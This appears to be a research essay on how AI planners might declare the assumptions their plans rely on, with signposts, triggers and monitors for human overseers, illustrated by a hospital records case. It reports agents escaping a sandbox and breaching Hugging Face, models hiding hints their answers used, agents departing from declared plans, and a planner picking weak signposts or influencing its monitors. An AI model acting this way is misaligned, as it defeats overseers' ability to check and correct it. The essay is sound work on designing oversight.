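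The two approaches solved similar shares of the problems. Conservative planning usually led to far fewer failed attempts, though not when the models wrote formal descriptions of the household tasks. In the coin problems, aggressive planning needed about 40 per cent fewer calls to the model if the model had useful statistics, for example that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83 per cent of buildings. Without the statistics, it saved few calls. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend conservative planning where failures have serious consequences, such as in laboratory procedures, and aggressive planning where mistakes are easy to undo and the background knowledge is reliable.

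The models that wrote formal descriptions tended to enter likely connections as facts, so the planning program couldn't tell guesses from observations. A route that relies on four independent guesses, each 83 per cent likely to be right, will fail slightly more often than not, but it will still pass a validity check. The experiment used accurate statistics, so it didn't measure how much harm inaccurate ones would do.

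If the agent keeps a record of what it has observed, a program can use regression to find the plan's assumptions, including any the language model didn't mention. The program computes what the plan needs at the start and subtracts the observed facts, and what remains is the list of assumptions. In the coin problem, the list would include the guessed connections on the chosen route but no other connections. This doesn't work for a plan written in ordinary language, so someone has to ask its author what it assumes.

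### Complete only within the model

Suppose the taxi reaches the park after the gates have been locked for the night. The plan fails even though every condition on the computed lists is true, because the model didn't include the gates. A modeler could add "park open" to the preconditions for unloading, and then "Fred still wants to go", but there would always be another condition to add. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the *qualification problem*.

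A complete model of what each action requires and changes is manageable for a household robot in a simulator, where nine actions cover everything the robot can do. Nobody has a comparable model for a thirty-year plan. Engineers could list much of what building a new Thames barrier requires, such as land and permits, and a program could use that list to compute what the Environment Agency needs to have in place by each date. But they could not list everything the barrier would change, since it might affect where people choose to live and what later governments are willing to pay for.

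Even a good formal model would do only part of RAND's first two steps. Regression finds the conditions that a plan needs, all of which are load-bearing in the model, but it does not identify which ones are vulnerable. A formal version of Israel's defence plan in 1973 would have included the condition that Israel have enough warning to call up the reserves, but it would not have shown that intelligence officers might see the troops massing and mistake this for an exercise.

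## Whether AI planners declare the assumptions they rely on

When a language model plans in ordinary language, the overseer has to get the plan's assumptions from the model. This requires the model to be aware of what its plan relies on, at least in the sense that the assumptions appear in its reasoning or come up when someone asks. The model has to list every load-bearing assumption, and the list has to be truthful, meaning that the plan rests on each item in it. The model also has to follow the plan it declared, because otherwise the list describes a different plan from the one it is using.

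A planner can meet some of these conditions and not others. Suppose an AI system makes a plan for a hospital's drug purchases that relies on one supplier continuing to deliver. The system may never have considered that the supplier could stop, or it may have considered this and left it off its list of assumptions. It may have listed the exchange rate instead, which sounds prudent but makes no difference to the plan. Or it may have declared every assumption correctly and then switched to a different drug in the third week.

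### Assumptions the planner never noticed

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied why AI agents fail as their tasks get longer. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, the command line, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms, and lengthened the tasks by adding steps or combining several tasks. Of 3,132 attempts, 1,995 failed. They had a language model sort the failures into seven classes, including *false assumption*.

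One agent on a shop's administration site read "126 records found" as the total number of customer reviews and answered 126. Another assumed that every table in a database had a "created_at" column and kept writing queries that used it.

These failures were a small part of the total. They made up 5.4 per cent of Claude's failures on websites, 1.4 per cent of GPT's failures there, and 7.5 per cent of GPT's failures on databases. The paper gives no overall share, but it can be at most about 2.5 per cent for GPT and 4.4 per cent for Claude, which are the shares for false assumptions and forgotten constraints combined. Planning errors, such as doing steps in the wrong order, made up 65 per cent of GPT's failures and 47 per cent of Claude's.

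The true share is probably higher, because the class is narrow. Wang, Bai and colleagues class an agent's false belief that a page has finished loading as an environment failure, and its made-up definition of "churned users" as an instruction failure. Under RAND's method, both would count as assumptions. Environment and instruction failures together made up 49 per cent of Claude's total, though some of them surely did not involve assumptions.

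The classification is also somewhat uncertain. On 40 failures, the language model agreed well with one human annotator (κ = 0.84, where κ measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect). Two human experts agreed less with each other (κ = 0.61), which suggests the classes are hard to tell apart. The paper is inconsistent about which models it tested, since one caption names GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

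Wang, Bai and colleagues also argue that early assumptions go unchecked as runs get longer. In their account, an agent adopts a premise near the start, reuses it at every step, and treats later results as confirming it. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. With the robot arms, GPT's success rate fell from 93 per cent on the shortest tasks to 7 per cent on the longest, but the language model attributed about 95 per cent of the failures there to planning errors.

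There is better evidence that early mistakes in general are hard to undo. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer questions by moving step by step through a network of facts. When it picked whichever step looked best at the time, it usually left the correct path within the first few steps and rarely got back. This method did as well as one that looked ahead when the researchers forced a correct first step, but every method failed when they forced a bad one. The model had access to all the relevant information, so the problem was a lack of foresight rather than missing information. A false premise at the start of a plan could plausibly do similar damage, since the later steps depend on it.

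Unnoticed assumptions can also be dangerous outside the laboratory. Wang, Bai and colleagues cite an incident from another study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which an attacker posed as an agent's owner in a new communication channel. The agent carried out privileged commands without checking who had sent them. If the agent had listed the assumption that messages in this channel came from its owner, an overseer could easily have checked it, but an agent that never questioned the assumption was unlikely to list it.

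### Extracting assumptions from the reasoning

Some assumptions appear in a model's reasoning, but only in passing. In *From Assumptions to Actions*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026) built a system called Planner-Composer-Evaluator to collect them. They tested it on pairs of simulated household robots. Each robot sees only part of the home, and talking to its partner takes time.

The system makes each decision in three stages. The Planner, a language model, considers the available actions and proposes one. The Composer reads the Planner's reasoning, picks out the assumptions, and arranges them in a tree. Each branching point is an assumption that may be true or false, and each path ends in an action that suits that combination. If the reasoning is vague, the Composer adds assumptions of its own. The Evaluator then scores every path:

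*U* = *L* × *G* − *λC*

Here *L* is the estimated chance that the path's assumptions are true, *G* is how much the action would help if they are, *C* is the cost of moving or talking, and *λ* is the weight given to cost. The system takes the action with the highest score.

In one of the paper's cases, a robot called Alice is holding an object she has to deliver to a nearby table. The Planner suggests going to the distant kitchen first, because kitchens contain food. The Composer adds an assumption missing from the Planner's reasoning, that her partner Bob may already have cleared the kitchen. With invented numbers and *λ* = 1, going to the kitchen might score 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.18 and delivering the object 1 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35, so Alice delivers the object.

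With GPT-4o mini, the full system took 42.8 steps on average to finish a set of household tasks, about 8 per cent fewer than the 46.7 the Planner took alone, but it used two-thirds more text. In a second simulation, it delivered 87.5 per cent of the target objects, compared with 81.3 per cent for the best rival system. It also beat the rivals with two other small models.

Listing the assumptions did not produce the gain by itself. When Seo and colleagues removed the Evaluator but kept the tree, the system took 47.3 steps, slightly more than the Planner alone. The gain is also fragile. The household set had only ten tasks, and when the system kept the last two or four messages instead of the standard three, it took almost 50 steps, more than the Planner alone at the standard setting.

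To find out whether the assumptions were any good, human experts judged them one by one. They accepted 80.6 per cent overall, and 76.7 per cent where the Planner's reasoning was vaguest. This measures *precision*, but completeness depends on *recall*:

precision = valid assumptions listed ÷ all assumptions listed

recall = load-bearing assumptions listed ÷ all load-bearing assumptions

Suppose a plan has ten load-bearing assumptions and the planner lists five items, four of which are among the ten. Precision is 80 per cent, but recall is only 40 per cent, and the overseer would not know about the other six.

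Seo and colleagues had four experts build their own trees from the same information. Reviewers who did not know the source of each tree gave the experts slightly higher marks than the Composer, for example 6.6 against 6.3 out of 7 for extracting assumptions accurately. The researchers could also have measured recall by counting how many of the experts' assumptions the Composer missed, but they report no such count.

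The Evaluator's scores were only moderately close to the human experts' scores. On a five-point scale, its estimates of how likely a path's assumptions were differed from theirs by 0.91 points on average. Always answering 3 would have given an average difference of 1.2 if the experts had used all five scores equally often.

Assumptions are also easy to find in household simulations. The robots mostly need to know where things are and what their partner has done, and they can find out by opening a cupboard or asking. The planners of a new Thames barrier have no similar way to check how quickly the sea will rise by 2070.

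### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The Composer works from the Planner's written reasoning, so it will miss anything that influenced the plan but wasn't written there. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested whether models disclose the hints they rely on. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, then looked at cases where the model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the answer relied on the hint being right, and a reader of the reasoning would not have known.

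More recent measurements vary greatly between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports tests of 16 models in which researchers removed one reasoning step at a time. A step is *necessary* if removing it changes the answer, and *sufficient* if the model can recover the answer from that step alone. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus judged the sentiment of short texts and solved school mathematics problems, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary. For o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, 74 to 88 per cent were necessary on five of six tasks, and hardly any were sufficient. On the sixth, a set of medical questions, only 24 per cent were necessary.

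A low score doesn't prove that the reasoning was false. "The reviewer calls the film dull" may be an honest reason for judging a review negative, even if the model would have reached the same verdict without writing it down. A high score shows that the written steps matter, but not whether the model left out something else that mattered.

Models' omissions may also follow a pattern. In an experiment described in *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but mentioned fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. If planners behave similarly, they might flag a doubtful figure in their briefing but rely on a convenient one without mentioning it. An overseer needs to know about the convenient figure too, because it may be wrong later even if it is right today.

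The reasoning of newer models won't necessarily be easier to read. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

None of these experiments asked a model to list the assumptions behind a plan. That might be easier than giving an honest account of its own reasoning, because a planner could find the assumptions by examining the finished plan, as an outside reviewer would. It could notice that the hospital's plan depends on one supplier even if its original reasoning never mentioned the supplier. A planner whose stated reasoning is unfaithful could therefore still declare its assumptions well. Unfaithful reasoning matters more if the planner has some reason to hide an assumption, since its overseers then can't count on finding that assumption in its reasoning.

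### Following the declared plan

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three language models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on simulated household tasks, two sets of web tasks and software repairs. Each model wrote a plan and then acted one step at a time. The plan remained available to the model throughout, but the model was not forced to follow it. A program counted the plan as followed if every step it could check happened in the declared order, even with extra actions in between.

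Most runs failed this test. The models followed their plans in 22 to 27 per cent of the household runs and 12 to 25 per cent of the software repairs. On the two sets of web tasks, they did so in 28 to 45 per cent of runs (Mind2Web) and 42 to 68 per cent (WebArena).

In the household tasks, the models followed about 41 per cent of plans with four or five steps but only 12 per cent of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable, because a longer plan offers more chances to miss a step, but this decline was much steeper than it would have been if the models were equally reliable at every step. If they kept to each step 82 per cent of the time, they would follow about 41 per cent of the shorter plans and 28 per cent of the longer ones.

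These percentages are rough because it is hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan. On 100 household runs, the program agreed only weakly with each of two human annotators (κ = 0.31 and 0.34), and the annotators agreed with each other about as weakly (κ = 0.35).

One remedy is to build the plan into the program that controls the agent. In the simplest of several ways Oota and colleagues did this, the agent wrote a complete plan and the program carried it out without revisions. The table compares this method with the unenforced version for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

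| Tasks | Unenforced plans followed | Success, plan unenforced | Success, fixed plan enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 27% | 48% | 56% |
| Web (Mind2Web) | 45% | 4% | 5% |
| Software repairs | 25% | 36% | 37% |
| Web (WebArena) | 68% | 47% | 37% |

Holding the agent to a fixed plan helped a little in the first three sets but hurt in the fourth, presumably because it couldn't adapt to unexpected pages. Even with enforcement, the three models finished only 54 to 73 per cent of their fixed household plans within the step limit.

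The paper's largest gain, from 48 to 92 per cent on household tasks, came from a method that carries out several candidate plans and keeps the most promising result. Much of that gain was probably due to the extra attempts, since a method that divides each task into subgoals reached 96 per cent with three tries.

An agent is sometimes right to leave its plan, for example when it finds the cup in a different cupboard than it expected. But the new steps may rely on assumptions missing from the original declaration, so the planner would need to amend the declaration whenever it changes the plan. Oota and colleagues checked only the order of steps, so their study doesn't show whether an agent would do that.

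Their study also gives a reason not to rely on how good a plan looks. A language model rated the household plans from 0 to 3, and its ratings hardly predicted which tasks would succeed, with correlations of at most 0.18. Most average ratings were above 2.5, which left little variation that could predict success, but an overseer comparing plans that all look good would have the same problem.

### Negating what is on the list

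The simplest way for an overseer to check a planner's declared assumptions is to apply RAND's negation test to each one. The overseer tells the planner that the assumption is false, asks for a new plan, and sees whether anything important changes. If the hospital's planner listed the exchange rate but writes the same plan when told that the currency has fallen sharply, the exchange rate probably isn't load-bearing.

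Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the overseer needs a baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner changes its choice of supplier in 30 per cent of repeated runs with the same briefing. If it changes its choice in 35 per cent of runs after the overseer negates an assumption, there is very little evidence that it relies on that assumption, whereas 90 per cent would be strong evidence. The overseer should also negate something irrelevant, such as the colour of the delivery vans, in case the planner changes its plan whenever someone draws attention to a fact. It is best to use a fresh copy of the planner that hasn't seen the declaration, since the original might change its plan just to be consistent with its own list.

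Asking the planner for a new plan shows which assumptions it treats as important. To find out whether the original plan depends on an assumption, the overseer can run that plan in a simulation where the assumption is false. Both results together are more informative than either alone.

| | Original plan fails in the simulation | Original plan still works |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner changes the plan** | Load-bearing, and the planner takes it into account | A reason for preferring this plan, but not a condition of its success |
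| **Planner keeps the plan** | Load-bearing, but the planner has missed this | Not load-bearing |

The bottom-left cell is the most worrying, because a planner that ignores the loss of its only supplier has missed its dependence on that supplier, even if it listed "the supplier keeps delivering" as an assumption. However, this check needs a simulator that represents the supplier, and an overseer may not have one for a long plan.

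Researchers have tested parts of this approach on models' reasoning, by changing what a model has written and seeing whether its answer changes. Besides the experiments that removed steps, *Lie to Me* describes earlier work on Claude models by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. Apparently none of these studies negated the assumptions listed for a plan, so that test may still be only a proposal.

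### Finding what is missing

Negating the listed assumptions can show that a list is padded, but not that it is complete. To check for missing assumptions, the overseer has to negate ones that are not on the list. These could come from earlier plans that failed, a premortem, or a standard checklist about suppliers, money, staff and law.

If none of the unlisted candidates changes the plan, the overseer has some reassurance. When *n* randomly chosen candidates all turn out not to matter, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 3/*n* of the pool matters, which is 5 per cent for 60 candidates. This limit doesn't cover assumptions that nobody thought of, because they aren't in the pool.

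The overseer could instead plant an assumption, as in the experiments with hints. For example, the hospital could put a supplier's claimed capacity in one line of a long briefing. If changing that number changes the plan, the plan depends on it, and a complete declaration should include it. The overseer could estimate the planner's recall by repeating this with many facts. Researchers have tested the basic method on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, but using it on declarations would be new. It would work less well if the planner could recognise the planted facts.

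Another check is to have a person or a separate model write a rival list without seeing the planner's. The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many assumptions both have missed:

estimated total = planner's list × rival list ÷ items on both lists

Suppose the planner lists 12 load-bearing assumptions and the rival lists 10, with six on both. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the lists contain 16 different assumptions, so about four are probably missing from both. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

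The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. Two language models trained on much the same text may notice and overlook the same things. If that raised the overlap from six to eight, the estimate would fall to 15. The lists would then contain 14 different items, so only one would seem to be missing, although the true number could still be 20. A rival therefore needs different information or a different way of thinking. The critic in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' experiment had neither and made almost no difference.

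The experts' trees in Seo and colleagues' study are the closest thing to a test of rival lists, but the reviewers scored the quality of each tree, not what was missing from it. Comparing what rival lists omit would take fairly little work, since it requires only a set of plans, two or more independent lists of assumptions for each plan, and judges to decide which assumptions are load-bearing.

### Scoring past declarations

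When a plan fails because an assumption broke, an overseer can also check whether the planner had declared that assumption. If the planner declared 16 of 20 broken assumptions, its hit rate is 80 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent.

A planner could get a perfect hit rate by listing every assumption it can think of, so the overseer also has to count how many of the listed items were load-bearing. If the planner gives each assumption a probability *p* of failing, the overseer can use the *Brier score*, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the assumption failed and 0 if it held. Lower scores are better. A planner that gives a 10 per cent chance to assumptions that fail 10 per cent of the time scores 0.09, while one that gives 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

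Somebody has to decide why each plan failed, and the experts in Wang, Bai and colleagues' study often disagreed about that even for short computer tasks. The study's method of classifying failures could supply part of the record, but its agents didn't declare their assumptions. None of the studies above has scored declarations in this way.

A record would also take a long time to build for long plans, where overseers most need one. An overseer could score hundreds of week-long purchasing plans within a year. But a planner that reliably lists what could disrupt next week's deliveries may still overlook what could change over thirty years, such as the hospital moving or the drug becoming obsolete.

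## What declared assumptions give human overseers

An overseer may have to decide on a thirty-year plan long before the planner has a track record with such plans. Declared assumptions let the overseer split one very hard judgement into several easier ones and make some of them later, though they can't show that the plan will work.

### A smaller question

Overseers can check whether a declared assumption still holds by looking at one condition today, while judging whether the whole plan will succeed requires them to consider everything that could go wrong before it ends. A pharmacist who could not have planned a hospital's new records system can still check that a patient's list of drugs is the same in the old system and the new one.

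The overseer can also ask the smaller question again every month. These monthly checks provide evidence while there are still decisions to make, whereas a forecast of the plan's overall success can be checked only at the end, when the result comes too late to use.

Declared assumptions give overseers much better grounds for stopping a plan than for trusting it. If a load-bearing assumption has failed, the plan by definition needs a significant change, so the overseer has a good reason to stop it without understanding the rest. But the plan may still fail for some other reason even if every declared assumption holds.

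This matters less if the overseer releases authority in stages. As an invented example, suppose a £12 million project has a 40 per cent chance of failing, and a failed project loses everything spent on it. If the overseer commits all the money at the start, the expected loss is £4.8 million. Suppose instead that the overseer releases £2 million, then £4 million, then £6 million. If half of the failures show up before the second payment and another quarter before the third, the expected loss is 0.4 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 12), or £2.2 million.

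OpenAI has begun to grant authority over its own models in this way. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, in August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training that rewards good results) until smaller runs had provided more evidence. That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

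Some evidence also suggests that checking everything beforehand isn't enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations, started monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. An overseer who checked only before approval would have missed those failures, though this is OpenAI's own account and concerns a model's conduct rather than a plan's assumptions.

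Each checkpoint takes time, and a half-finished project can be worse than one that never started. A hospital group stuck with two records systems, for example, has to pay for both and keep them consistent. It therefore makes sense to put checkpoints at stages where the organisation could comfortably stay for a few months.

### A declaration for a hospital group

Suppose an AI system drafts an 18-month plan for a group of four hospitals to replace its records system. The hospitals would switch one at a time, in months 7, 10, 13 and 16, and the group would turn off the old system in month 18. The old system's supplier has promised to support it until month 21. The AI system submits this declaration with the plan (all the details are invented):

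| | Records | Training | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumption** | Drug and allergy records transfer correctly | Enough ward staff can use the new system when their hospital switches | All four hospitals leave the old system before its support ends |
| **Signpost** | Errors in 2,000 randomly chosen records from a trial transfer, four months before each switch | Share of ward staff who pass a practical test, ten weeks before each switch | Number of hospitals that have switched by the end of month 14 |
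| **Trigger** | More than 10 errors | Below 80 per cent | Fewer than three |
| **Independent monitor** | Hospital pharmacists, who draw the sample themselves | A local nursing school | The finance department |
| **Lead time** | Three months to correct the transfer program and repeat the trial | Six weeks of extra training | Four months to extend the contract |
| **Hedging action** | Put a read-only copy of the old records on every ward | Reserve temporary nurses and trainers | Pay now for the right to a six-month extension |
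| **Who may stop the plan** | The chief pharmacist | The chief nurse | The group's board |

The board, as overseer, can check the timing without technical knowledge. If extra training takes six weeks and the chief nurse needs one week to decide, three weeks remain. If the board takes a month to decide on the extension, the new contract is ready in month 19, two months early. The records trigger leaves much less time to spare. Counting the errors takes two weeks, deciding takes one and the correction takes about 13, for a total of about 16 of the 17 weeks available, so the board might well ask for an earlier trial.

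It should also ask why the sample is so large. With 2,000 records and a trigger of more than ten errors, the pharmacists would raise a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time if the true error rate were a tolerable 0.25 per cent, and would miss a dangerous rate of 1 per cent about as often. With 200 records and a trigger of two errors, they would miss the dangerous rate about 41 per cent of the time.

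Suppose the trial for the second hospital, in month 6, finds 14 errors. The chief pharmacist stops that switch without needing the agreement of the project's managers, who would have to explain the delay. The AI system traces most of the errors to patients with two record numbers and corrects the program. The repeated trial still finds 12 errors, so the second switch slips to month 13 and the third to month 16. Only two hospitals have switched by the end of month 14, which sets off the support trigger, and the board extends the contract. Without the extension, the last hospital would have switched in month 19, and the group would have had to turn off the old system just as its support ended.

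In this example, the pharmacists compared lists of drugs and the finance department counted hospitals, and nobody had to predict whether the project would succeed.

### How much risk is left

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much a declaration could help. It is purely illustrative, since nobody has measured the inputs. Suppose a plan fails with probability *F* if nobody monitors it. Its declared assumptions cover a share *c* of that risk, monitoring catches a share *d* of the covered failures in time, and the overseer can put right a share *r* of those caught. Then:

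remaining risk = *F*(1 − *cdr*)

With *F* = 0.40, *c* = 0.7, *d* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.75, the remaining risk is about 0.23. Halving *c* to 0.35 raises it to about 0.32. Because *c* is the share of the risk that the declared assumptions cover, not the share of assumptions declared, a planner could declare nineteen of twenty assumptions and still have a low *c* if the undeclared one is the one likely to fail.

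Halving *d* or *r* would have the same effect as halving *c*, because the three shares multiply. A hospital that notices every shortage of trained staff but can't find any trainers gains nothing from noticing. In this example, a complete list would reduce the remaining risk to 0.16, while perfect monitoring would reduce it only to 0.19, because the list has the lowest of the three shares.

The model leaves out false alarms. If they led the overseer to abandon 5 per cent of the plans that would have succeeded, the total chance of failure would rise from 0.23 to 0.26. The model also treats *F* as fixed, which is doubtful if the declaration affects which plans the overseer approves.

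### Gaps in the list, and who picks the signposts

In the model, undeclared assumptions account for 0.12 of the original 0.40, and monitoring the declared ones doesn't reduce that 0.12. Human institutions leave such gaps too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one AI developer for acknowledging that its safety arguments need many assumptions but not spelling them out. According to the review, developers might need to state, for example, the assumptions that a model's written reasoning is faithful and that the model isn't colluding with the AI system monitoring it.

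An overseer can catch some failures from undeclared assumptions with a performance signpost, which works even when the cause is unknown. The hospital group could count all medication mistakes, whether they come from a bad transfer, a confusing screen or a slow network. If this let the overseer prevent 30 per cent of these failures, the remaining risk in the model would fall from 0.23 to about 0.20. The overseer also needs the right to stop the plan when no trigger has gone off, or the declaration will limit when the overseer can step in.

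Neither remedy is enough against a planner that is hiding something. Such a planner would leave out the assumptions it least wanted anyone to check, so an estimate of *c* based on honest planners would be too high. The overseer would have to rely on tests such as rival lists and planted facts, which researchers have hardly tried on declarations.

A planner can also undermine the checks by choosing weak signposts. The hospital's AI system could propose measuring errors across all transferred data, most of which are addresses and appointment times. The readings would be accurate and look excellent even if many allergy records were missing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with AI companies in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and submitted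 it to a public leaderboard, but released a substantially different version. Sarma and colleagues want long-term funding for evaluators outside the leading AI companies.

The planner could suggest signposts while someone else chooses which ones to use and monitors them. The pharmacists are well placed to do this for the records because they know which errors would hurt patients. It is harder when the planner knows much more about the subject than anyone else, because an independent monitor can then be honest and still watch the wrong thing, as Israeli intelligence did in 1973.

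### Late signs, false alarms and false comfort

Some assumptions can fail and cause harm before any signpost moves. An allergy missing from a patient's record can kill the first patient it affects. The trial transfers expose errors before doctors use the records, but they would miss an error that arises only in daily use. When a planner can't offer a timely signpost, it should say so in the declaration. The overseer can then insist on prevention or a hedge before the plan starts, or refuse the plan. In the hospital example, the overseer would require the read-only copies to be on the wards before the first switch.

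A longer list can bring the opposite problem. Dewar estimates in his book that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of them not load-bearing or not vulnerable. If the hospital group checked 200 of them monthly for 18 months, and each check had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, it would get about 36 false alarms, or two a month. Managers would soon stop reading them. With only three assumptions and a few well-timed checks, there would probably be no false alarms. Limiting the list to load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions therefore helps make the alarms credible, though it risks dropping something important.

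A lack of alarms can also mislead overseers. In the model, if there are no false alarms and the plan reaches its last checkpoint without a true one, the chance that it will fail is still 0.176/0.776, or about 23 per cent. That is lower than the 40 per cent at the start, but a manager who has seen eighteen months of good readings may well think the danger is over.

Overseers may also approve riskier plans because they expect to catch the failures. With the same shares, a declaration has no net benefit once it leads an overseer to accept a plan with a 69 per cent chance of failing instead of one with a 40 per cent chance, since 0.69 × 0.58 is 0.40. If *c* is half what the overseer believes, the limit falls to 51 per cent. Overseers can guard against this by deciding whether a plan is acceptable before they read the declaration, then using the declaration only to add conditions. But they will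 then reject some plans that monitoring would have made safe enough.

### Agents that act faster than people review

Monthly counts suit a plan that people carry out, but an AI agent could overwrite every patient's record in one night, long before the pharmacists' next check.

OpenAI has published figures on how quickly people can respond to such agents. In July 2026, its agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with a better monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. People would then have had more than a day to intervene. However, OpenAI tested the system on an attack it already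 knew about, and the agents had no chance to react to the new monitoring.

In September, a model in training found a gap in the network settings and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has since built a control that stops further output from a research run within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. These times add up to almost 19 minutes, not counting the time the person needs to understand the alert. An agent that acts every five seconds would take about 220 actions in that time. Most would probably be harmless, but a single action could delete a database.

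People can't become much faster, so the alternatives are to stop the agent automatically or restrict what it can do. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that OpenAI's guidelines from late September recommend an alert that contacts someone on call and automatically pauses the affected run. That person can then safely take an hour to decide whether to restart the agent. In the hospital plan, the agent could write to a copy of the records while the originals stayed locked until the pharmacists had finished. This would slow the agent somewhat, but only at the steps that nobody could undo.

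Other AI systems can also do the first round of review. In OpenAI's system, one layer looks for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models then read its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the whole record before alerting a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents take 100,000 actions a day and ten are harmful. The first layer flags 99 per cent of the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the rest, and the second layer passes on 95 per cent of the flagged harmful actions and 5 per cent of the other flagged ones. People would then get about 60 alerts a day, nine of them real, instead of about 1,000. This assumes that the second layer doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first, which is uncertain if both are similar models.

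### Approving the shaping actions separately

An overseer who approves a plan hasn't approved everything the planner might do to keep its assumptions true. To keep the training assumption true, the hospital's AI system could arrange more classes, which would improve the reading by preparing the staff. It could also ask the nursing school for an easier test, or persuade the chief nurse that 75 per cent is close enough. Either of these would improve the reading without preparing the staff.

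The declaration should therefore list each shaping action and the people it would affect, so that the overseer can approve each action separately. Actions aimed at the monitors, the triggers or the overseer should be prohibited. Some hedging actions also need separate approval, because a planner could ask for extra money, computing power or access to other systems "just in case" and end up with much more power than the plan requires.

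Rules like these won't stop all of an AI system's influence on its overseer. Every progress report the system writes can shape the overseer's opinion, even if it contains no false statement. The monitors should at least send their readings directly to the overseer, not through the AI system.

### What developers and researchers already monitor

Declarations of this kind have several relatives, though most of them monitor a human plan about AI.

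The *safety case* is the closest in form to a plan with declared assumptions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer writes it and must specify its scope, such as who has access to the model and which safeguards are running. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly describes it as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. But that context can change after deployment.

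*Dynamic safety cases* address this by monitoring the argument's claims after approval. Denney and colleagues first proposed them for other safety-critical systems, and Cârlan and colleagues applied them to frontier AI in 2024. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a later version by Denney and colleagues, in which counts from a running system update the probabilities in the argument. In a simple version, the hospital group might first expect one error in 400 records and give that expectation the weight of 400 observations. After finding 14 errors in 2,000 more records, it would raise its estimate from 0.25 per cent to 15/2,400, or about 0.63 per cent.

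Keeping such an argument current takes a lot of work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the obstacles as too much incoming evidence, the difficulty of revising the argument automatically when a model's behaviour changes, and the lack of common standards. These obstacles would probably be less severe when monitoring three assumptions about a records system than when monitoring every claim about a widely used model.

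OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) extends the idea to training. OpenAI now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of finished models. They include dissents written as premortems, approval by named senior staff, and the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version of the model.

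In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One worry is "the enumeration pattern", presumably the habit of relying on a list of known risks, which is an example of the undeclared-assumptions problem. The blogger also wants developers to count an incident whenever a model attempts something it shouldn't, even if the attempt fails. This would give developers an earlier signpost, since failed attempts are likely to come before successful ones.

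*If-then commitments* are simpler. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. The assumption is that the model can't yet do the dangerous thing, the signpost is its test results, and the trigger is the capability level. METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve company policies of this type. METR found that three of them only expressed an intention to explore oversight by outsiders or boards, which is much weaker than having a pharmacist who can stop the project.

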